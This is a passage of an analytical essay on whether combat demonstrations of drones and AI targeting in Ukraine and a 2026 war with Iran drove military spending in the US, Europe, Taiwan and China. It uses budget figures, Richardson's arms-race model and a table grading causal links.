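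Neither Hurst nor Whitney cited the war with Iran in the remarks that DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense reported, although the fighting had only just stopped. Jensen, the CSIS analyst, did make the connection, telling Task & Purpose that Iran had used "$100,000 drones" to destroy radars worth millions. According to the same article, US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, also wanted the DAWG's help against drug traffickers.

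The Senate Appropriations Committee named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as reasons for its bill. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it also said that American operations in 2026 had exposed low stocks of munitions and slow purchases of new technology. The committee learned this from America's own performance rather than from an enemy's weapon, and its priorities match that lesson. The bill provides $47.2 billion for additional munitions and faster production, more than seven times what it provides for drones and counter-drone systems.

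### Learning too slowly, or learning the wrong thing

The same Senate statement criticises the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in American training and doctrine. It also objects to funding lasting needs with one-time money, because manufacturers won't build factories without steady orders. Almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share to specific purchases. So money was not the only obstacle, which is consistent with the bottlenecks Steckler described.

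Whitney replies that drones now change "in a timeframe of weeks", so the Pentagon should not commit to one design for years. Funding the DAWG as research would let it buy small batches, test them and move on to newer designs. This suits the pace of the war in Ukraine but gives manufacturers less certainty than the Senate committee thinks they need. The Pentagon had begun receiving small drones under its separate "drone dominance" programme by June 2026, and Hegseth promised hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones within the year and millions later.

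Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks losing the reconciliation bill need not be a disaster for the DAWG. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*, that because the money covers five years, the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion now and "not really change their plan at all". But even the more generous Senate bill offers less than half that amount.

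The Pentagon could find the rest of the money by buying fewer traditional weapons, a possibility that its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, raised in June (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The analyst Byron Callan doubted that Congress would agree, because aircraft and missile factories employ many more voters than drone programmes do. Giving up interceptors and long-range missiles to buy small drones might also be a military mistake. Those were the weapons that ran short in the war with Iran, and Ukraine turned to small drones to solve a problem that the United States may not have.

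Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, made a similar argument about NATO in 2025. Ukraine relies on small drones partly because it lacks enough artillery, aircraft and missiles, and Russia has become better than any other army at stopping them. Bronk thought NATO should concentrate on air power that Russia has more trouble countering, rather than make attack drones its main source of firepower. He also wanted better defences against Russian drones. Supporters of mass drone purchases can reply that missiles take years to build, as the shortage in 2026 showed, and that cheap drones can at least keep a force fighting until the missiles arrive.

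### Europe's eastern flank

European governments had a more direct reason to buy drone defences. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and NATO fighters shot some of them down with missiles that cost far more than the drones. The European Commission soon proposed what politicians called a "drone wall", a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the EU's eastern border. Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Norway had discussed a similar idea in 2024. A few months before the incursion, the Commission had turned down a request from Estonia and Lithuania to fund part of it.

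In October 2025 the Commission set a target of initial capacity by the end of 2026 and a fully working system a year later. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, doubted that a drone wall was realistic within three or four years. Southern and western members objected that drones could threaten them too, since an attacker can launch them from a ship or a truck. In response, the Commission widened the plan to the whole EU and renamed it the European Drone Defence Initiative. The change won broader support but spread the effort beyond the border that Russian drones were most likely to cross.

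Much of the money comes as loans from SAFE, a €150 billion fund the EU created in May 2025. Governments can use the loans to buy weapons, mostly together with other countries. These can include drones and counter-drone systems, but also artillery and missiles, so the total is a poor measure of spending on drones.

Individual contracts are easier to interpret. In January 2026 Poland signed one worth about €2 billion for San, a system that combines guns, missiles, jammers and interceptor drones, with delivery due within two years. That is slightly more than the additional $2 billion that the US Senate committee later proposed for the counter-drone task force. In February Germany approved first orders worth about €540 million for one-way attack drones from two start-ups, Helsing and Stark, partly to equip the brigade it is stationing in Lithuania.

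In June 2025, Britain promised to spend more than £4 billion on uncrewed systems during the current parliament and planned to spend £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors to weapons by 2027. Its defence review cited Ukraine's experience. NATO had bought its own version of the Maven targeting system in March 2025. Britain and NATO made these decisions months before Admiral Cooper praised AI targeting in the war with Iran.

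Europeans are also buying access to Ukrainian experience. Denmark pays Ukrainian factories directly to make weapons for Ukraine, and other donors have copied this arrangement. A German-Ukrainian joint venture delivered its first drone in February 2026, and Britain has arranged to build a Ukrainian-designed interceptor. These partnerships partly address the criticism that Europe learns too slowly, since a company working with Ukrainian units hears about a failed design within weeks. But European armies may not learn as fast, because most of the early output goes to Ukraine.

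The United States may pay for a small part of the region's defences. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $175 million for the Baltic states and $750 million for Ukraine, without saying how much of either sum would go to drones.

### Filling the Taiwan Strait with drones

In a June 2024 interview with the Washington Post, Admiral Paparo described the best-known plan for using drones to defend Taiwan. If China invaded, he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Large numbers of drones, uncrewed boats and underwater craft would attack the Chinese fleet as it crossed and keep it busy for about a month while American and allied forces arrived.

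Paparo said the plan relied on classified capabilities, which he did not describe. This is close to what Green and Long would advise, because he told Beijing what an invasion would face without revealing how to counter it. The credibility of such a threat also depends on weapons stocks, and Replicator, which was supposed to supply many of the drones, missed its target a year later.

Taiwan needs its own drones because any that are still in the United States when a war begins could arrive too late. In June 2024 Washington approved the sale of up to 720 Switchblade and 291 Altius one-way attack drones for about $360 million, and the first Altius drones arrived in 2025. In July 2025 Taiwan's defence ministry announced plans to buy 48,750 drones from local manufacturers, 11,270 in 2026 and 37,480 in 2027. The Senate bill would add $1 billion in security assistance for Taiwan and the Philippines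 together.

In November 2025, President Lai Ching-te proposed spending much more, through a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) over eight years. It would pay for air defences, missiles and over 200,000 drones. Opposition parties, which held a majority in the legislature, were still blocking the bill in early 2026. They said they supported defence spending but would not approve the budget without more detail about what the government would buy. Lai's supporters answered that the delay weakened deterrence.

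If Taiwan launched drones at Ukraine's rate of over 6,600 strikes a day, using one drone per strike, its 48,750 drones would last just over a week, and 200,000 would last about a month.

This is only a rough guide, because an invasion fleet has far fewer targets than a front more than 1,000 kilometres long, and stopping a landing ship matters more than hitting a truck. But many of Ukraine's drones would be useless against the fleet until it neared the shore. They cannot cross the strait, would struggle in the strong winds, and carry too little explosive to sink a large ship. Taiwan could use Ukraine's methods against troops on the beaches, but to attack ships farther out it would need larger drones, uncrewed boats and anti-ship missiles, which cost more and take longer to build.

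American critics have long accused Taiwan of spending too much on fighter jets and tanks that China could destroy early in a war. Taiwanese officers reply that they need jets in peacetime too, to meet the Chinese aircraft that fly near the island almost every day. Small drones cannot do that job, so even a government convinced by Ukraine's use of drones would have to divide its money between drones and jets.

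## How much of the new spending did the demonstrations cause?

Taiwan's military spending rose by 14% in 2025, the largest increase since at least 1988. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets worldwide, linked the rise to tension in the Taiwan Strait and to larger and more complex Chinese exercises around the island. President Trump had also called on Taiwan to spend 10% of its GDP on defence. The war in Ukraine probably influenced Taiwan's plans to buy drones, but Taiwan would have had these other reasons to raise its budget even if drones had not been used in Ukraine.

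A demonstration caused some spending if the government would otherwise have spent less or bought something else. Nobody can observe what the government would have done without the demonstration, so the evidence for causation has to be indirect.

### What would count as evidence

A contract signed before a war can't be a response to it, but we can't conclude that the war caused a contract just because it was signed later.

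Changes in what a government buys are better evidence of what it is reacting to than changes in how much it spends. A frightened government may buy more of everything, so a bigger budget is weak evidence that it is reacting to any particular weapon. If spending on drone defences doubles while the rest of the budget stays flat, drones are probably part of the reason.

Documents that cite the war also help show whether it caused the spending. Those that officials wrote for one another, such as the PLA's internal studies of 1991, are better evidence than requests to a legislature, because officials asking for money have a motive to cite whichever war is in the news.

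India's 2025 budget shows a clear effect of war on military spending. In May 2025, India fought Pakistan with combat aircraft, drones and missiles. According to SIPRI, India's revised capital spending on military aircraft was 50% higher than originally budgeted, and the air force's operating and personnel costs were 18% higher. India set the original budget before the fighting, so the difference is a reasonable estimate of the war's effect. But India was reacting to a war it fought itself, and China has published no comparable figures for wars it only watched.

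It also helps to compare governments that saw the same war but did not face the same threat. SIPRI's inflation-adjusted figures allow a rough comparison.

| State or region | Change in military spending, 2025 | Change, 2016–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Central and Western Europe | +16% | +81% |
| Taiwan | +14% | +59% |
| Japan | +9.7% | +61% |
| China | +7.4% | +62% |
| South America | +3.4% | +5.7% |
| United States | −7.5% | +11% |

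South American governments could watch the same drone footage from Ukraine as Poland's government, yet their military spending hardly grew over the decade. Brazil's rose by 13% in 2025, mainly because of naval technology and personnel costs, while spending in the rest of the continent was roughly flat. Seeing a weapon work apparently does little to raise a government's total military spending unless it also fears someone who might use that weapon. The comparison can't show how much the footage added to that fear in Europe, because European governments faced the threat and saw the footage at the same time.

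Threat does not fully explain the changes in military spending either. Belgium's spending rose by 59% in 2025, more than twice as fast as Poland's, although Belgium is much farther from Russia. Britain's fell by 2%. Iran spent 5.6% less than in 2024, although Israel bombed it that June. Alliance commitments and a country's finances can affect its spending more than the demonstrations its generals have seen.

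The fall in American spending can mislead anyone looking for reactions in spending totals, because SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor. Congress provided $127 billion through the Pentagon to support Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, but the United States approved no new Pentagon money for Ukraine in 2025. An analyst who saw spending rise and then fall might wrongly conclude that Washington had become less alarmed by the war.

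### Other reasons to spend

Many purchases made after a demonstration were planned before it. Japan's spending increase is part of a build-up it launched in 2022, and China has long been working to fully modernise its forces by 2035.

General rearmament is another cause, and in the American case we can estimate its size. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* puts the requested increase in total defence spending at about 44%, the largest since the Korean War. If the 2026 autonomy line of $13.4 billion had grown at the same rate, it would have reached $19.3 billion. The closest comparable figure in the 2027 request is $25.7 billion. General growth therefore accounts for $5.9 billion of the $12.3 billion rise, or nearly half. The other $6.4 billion is left for all the causes specific to drones, including Ukraine, Iran, cheaper parts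 and the targets that Replicator missed. This estimate is rough because the categories may not match exactly and foreign wars may also have contributed to the general increase.

Cheaper technology would have spread drones even in a peaceful decade. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that the fighting in Ukraine, in the Red Sea, and between Israel and Iran has "brutally demonstrated" a change in warfare. But he attributes the change to AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and the spread of precision guidance, which is about fifty years old. He calls the result "precise mass", meaning large numbers of accurate weapons that almost any country can now afford. These wars showed that drones work in the same years that drone prices fell, so a government may buy them for either reason.

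Domestic politics and industry also create pressure to spend. American officials were talking about an AI race before the wars in Ukraine and Iran. In 2020 Will Roper, who ran the US Air Force's purchasing, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Lawfare quotes Hegseth's assertion that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and notes that companies and members of Congress often cite a race with China to argue for light regulation of American AI firms. Industry can also slow a response, since the makers of aircraft and missiles have a strong incentive to defend their share of the budget.

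### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather, began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model describes how one state's spending responds to another's:

*yearly change in own spending = k × rival's spending − a × own spending + g*

The number *k* measures how strongly the state reacts to its rival, and *a* measures what Richardson called fatigue, the tendency of a large budget to hold back its own growth. The constant *g* stands for everything that would make the state arm regardless of what its rival spent. Richardson thought of *g* as grievance, but it can also include old plans or lobbying.

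Suppose *k* is 0.2, *a* is 0.3, *g* is 10 and the rival spends 100. The right-hand side is zero, and the state's spending stops changing, when that spending reaches (0.2 × 100 + 10) ÷ 0.3 = 100. Now suppose either that a dramatic war makes the state more sensitive to its rival, raising *k* to 0.25, or that arms companies win an argument at home, raising *g* to 13. Spending goes up in both cases, and an outsider could take either increase for a reaction to the war.

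| | *k* | *g* | Spending settles at | After the rival adds 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 10 | 100 | 106.7 | 6.7 |
| Stronger reaction to the rival | 0.25 | 10 | 116.7 | 125 | 8.3 |
| Stronger pressure at home | 0.20 | 13 | 110 | 116.7 | 6.7 |

The two explanations imply different spending only when the rival's spending changes again. If the rival adds 10, the more reactive state eventually adds 8.3, while the state with stronger domestic pressure adds 6.7, as it would have before.

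This test is hard to carry out. Spending closes 30% of the remaining gap each year, so in the first year one state would add only 2.5 units and the other 2. An analyst would have to detect that difference in a budget of more than 100. The uncertainty over China's real spending is larger than half a unit.

Small differences in *k* matter much more if both states react. With the original numbers on both sides, each state's spending settles at 100. If *k* rises to 0.25 for both, each settles at 200, but raising *g* to 13 for both instead brings each only to 130. Once *k* reaches 0.3 in this example, spending never stops growing, which Richardson thought could end in war.

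Richardson took the rapid growth in spending by Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for his arms race model. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains why this kind of evidence is weak. Two states' spending can grow in the same way without either reacting to the other, if each state's arms industry pushes for more every year or if both states fear a third. Fear of a third state is a real possibility among the United States, China and Russia.

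Later researchers estimated the equation from yearly spending data. According to Smith, most surveys of this work found only limited evidence of stable reactions. The strongest evidence came from India and Pakistan, where it was fairly consistent for 1962–97, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became openly nuclear-armed. Results also depended on choices such as the exchange rate, and a determined researcher could keep changing the specification until it confirmed what they already believed. The best predictor of a state's spending is usually what it spent the year before.

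These failures don't show that states ignore each other, because states may react in ways that a spending total can't capture, as castle builders and the designers of siege weapons once did. For example, the reactions that Lee and Bondar traced in China were drone defences and new drills, which may cost little or replace something older. A combat demonstration can also change what a rival believes a weapon does without changing either side's budget. Richardson himself said the equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

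### Is there a race to explain?

Kempkey and colleagues think there is strong evidence that smaller wars speed up the development of military AI and spread it to other states. They are much less certain that this contributes to an arms race between great powers and makes war between them more likely.

The evidence shows that war spreads military capability, but much of it travels through trade, shared factories and advice from partners rather than through videos. Russian drones get an estimated four-fifths of their most important electronics from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers to Russia's drone factory at Alabuga, and those who assemble drones there will learn how to make them even if no one posts footage of a strike. Lessons from Iranian-designed drones used in Ukraine have fed into weapons that later went to the Houthis and Hezbollah.

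Kempkey and colleagues point out that armed forces elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons and drone defences as drones proved decisive in Ukraine. This evidence of an effect on rivals' budgets rests mostly on timing, and they concede that much of the investment "may owe little" to any particular demonstration. They also stress that their probability ratings concern the direction of an effect and not its size, so the ratings don't show what share of a drone budget the war in Ukraine caused.

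Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, went further and denied that there was a military AI arms race at all. Scharre used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. American research spending on military AI was about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget, which Scharre thought far too little to count as a race.

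Scharre's conclusion about the United States and China still holds on 2025 figures. American spending fell, while China's grew by 7.4%, which is above Wallace's normal rate but below that of an arms race. China spent 1.7% of its GDP, equal to its average since 2016. SIPRI calls the 2025 rise China's largest yearly increase in a decade. But the official budget grew no faster than in the previous two years, so flat prices probably explain the large increase better than a decision to speed up spending.

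The American request for 2027 is a 44% increase, well beyond anything in Wallace's range, but $350 billion of the increase depends on the reconciliation bill, which by December had little chance of passing. Without that money the increase is about $95 billion, or some 9% before inflation, which is below Wallace's line. The Senate Appropriations Committee wants to move into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money. If all of that were added to the $95 billion, the increase would be about 15%. American spending would then be growing at the pace of an arms race while China's was not, and Wallace's definition requires both.

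Europe fits the definition somewhat better, because both sides have been arming quickly, but not at the same pace in the same year. In 2025, Germany's spending rose by 24%, its third year of double-digit growth, and Poland's by 23%, while Russia's rose by only 5.9%, its slowest increase since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Wallace's test can miss a buildup in cheap weapons. If a military that spends 0.7% of its budget on AI doubled that amount every year for three years and kept its other spending constant, its AI spending would grow eightfold. Its total budget would still grow by less than 3% in each year, which is too little for the test to count as unusual. Growth rates for small programmes have the opposite problem, because any new office that receives substantial funding will show a very high rate.

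Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and worried more about haste than about cost. If governments believe they are in a race, they may field systems before testing them properly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* cites the V-22, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, as one example of haste. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the haste on a funding deadline, not on a foreign rival. An outsider who saw only the skipped tests could have mistaken them for a symptom of an arms race.

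### Who can copy what they see

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, uses "adoption capacity" theory to offer a different explanation of who responds and how fast. Under this theory, a military innovation spreads quickly if it is cheap and does not disrupt the organisation that has to use it. It spreads slowly if it is expensive, relies on technology that only armed forces develop, or threatens the people in charge, as uncrewed aircraft may threaten fighter pilots.

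Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was best at using battleships and at first expected the carrier's planes to act as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a floating airfield. Inventing the carrier did not teach Britain the best way to use it, and watching another country's carrier would hardly have taught it more.

If Horowitz is right, the speed of a country's response is poor evidence of how impressive a demonstration was. Poland could order Turkish drones little more than six months after the war in Nagorno-Karabakh because it needed only money and a supplier. Faster targeting requires commanders to share data and give up some control over decisions, so China would need years to achieve it even if the war with Iran had convinced all its generals that it was worthwhile.

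Horowitz also described two possible futures for AI. If civilian companies keep leading its development, military uses should spread quickly, because the image recognition that tags holiday photographs can also find vehicles in drone video. If the most useful military applications need specialised research or enormous computing power, the leaders could keep their advantage for longer. Kempkey and colleagues cite Horowitz for the possibility that AI favours first movers, but that applies only in the second future. In the first, most armed forces would eventually acquire the technology even if no one had demonstrated it in combat.

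The Carnegie Endowment's study of American drones suggests that AI, which already has a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, could be harder to put into physical autonomous systems and may spread more slowly there. Software may therefore change how a military fights before it has much effect on the budget.

### Rivalry as the common cause

Researchers studying arms races and war have had a similar problem establishing cause and effect. In a 1979 article, Wallace found that arms races were very likely to end in war. Other researchers criticised his methods and choice of cases, and nobody could replicate the result. Richardson had already noticed that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

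Later researchers studied rivalries, which are pairs of states with a long history of disputes. Kempkey and colleagues cite research finding that about 5% of pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars. They also cite a 2011 study by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl, which found that arms races are most dangerous within an existing rivalry. Researchers still disagree about whether arming causes the wars or hostility causes both.

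The same doubt applies to combat demonstrations. China and the United States were preparing to fight over Taiwan before either had seen AI targeting in a war, and each would have watched the other's weapons closely anyway. The dispute over Taiwan, which belongs in Richardson's *g*, keeps both budgets growing and makes each new demonstration look alarming.

### Grading the links

In the table, a link is strong if a document or a copied design connects the change to the war and other causes can't easily explain the change. A link is moderate if the timing and content fit but another cause could plausibly explain the change. A link is weak if it rests mainly on timing or concerns a plan that already existed.

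| What happened | What changed | Best evidence for a link | Main rival cause | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers | Chinese drill against a drone attack | The drill resembled the raid | China was already training against drones | Moderate |
| Drone warfare in Ukraine | China's total defence budget | None; growth stayed near 7% | Long-term modernisation | No visible effect |
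| American AI targeting in Iran | China's network for finding and striking targets | Chinese commentators cited the war | Work began before the war | Weak |
| Russian and Iranian use of the Shahed | The American LUCAS drone | Engineers copied a captured Shahed | A general need for cheap weapons | Strong |
| Drone warfare in Ukraine | Drones' larger share of the American request | A general cited Ukraine | Replicator, which was aimed at China | Moderate |
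| The war with Iran | Maven's permanent place in the budget | The order came ten days into the war | Maven was already in wide use | Weak |
| The war with Iran | Money for munitions in the Senate bill | The committee cited the year's operations | Shortages that officials already knew about | Fairly strong |

The composition of the munitions money links it unusually clearly to the war. Of the $47.2 billion, $40.6 billion would pay for new multiyear contracts to increase production of nine weapons, including Patriot and THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. Among the nine are the types that the war used up or that analysts feared it would. But this is little evidence about the effect of AI, because the United States was responding to its own munitions shortages.

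The same bill gives less money to cheap weapons than to hypersonic ones. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1.9 billion for new munitions, including low-cost cruise missiles, and over $7.5 billion for hypersonic weapons and test facilities. The hypersonic funding is more than three times what the committee gave the DAWG and the counter-drone task force together. These priorities suggest that lawmakers did not conclude from Ukraine and Iran that cheap drones would decide the next war.

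It is harder to judge how much the demonstrations influenced the proposal for a combatant command for drones. The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that its policy bill would permit the Pentagon to create the command, and presents this as a way to "adopt the future of warfare", but it names no particular war in that passage. Creating the command would be a bigger commitment than a one-year purchase, since commands tend to outlast the budgets that created them, but the Pentagon has not yet had to decide whether to do so.

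China's moderate grade is based on a drill, and its budget adds no support. Growth of 10% or more in the 2027 budget would be a clear break with the past decade, but it would not show whether Beijing was reacting to AI targeting, to the $1.5 trillion American request or to its own plans for Taiwan. Another 7% rise could still include a large shift in spending towards drones and AI.
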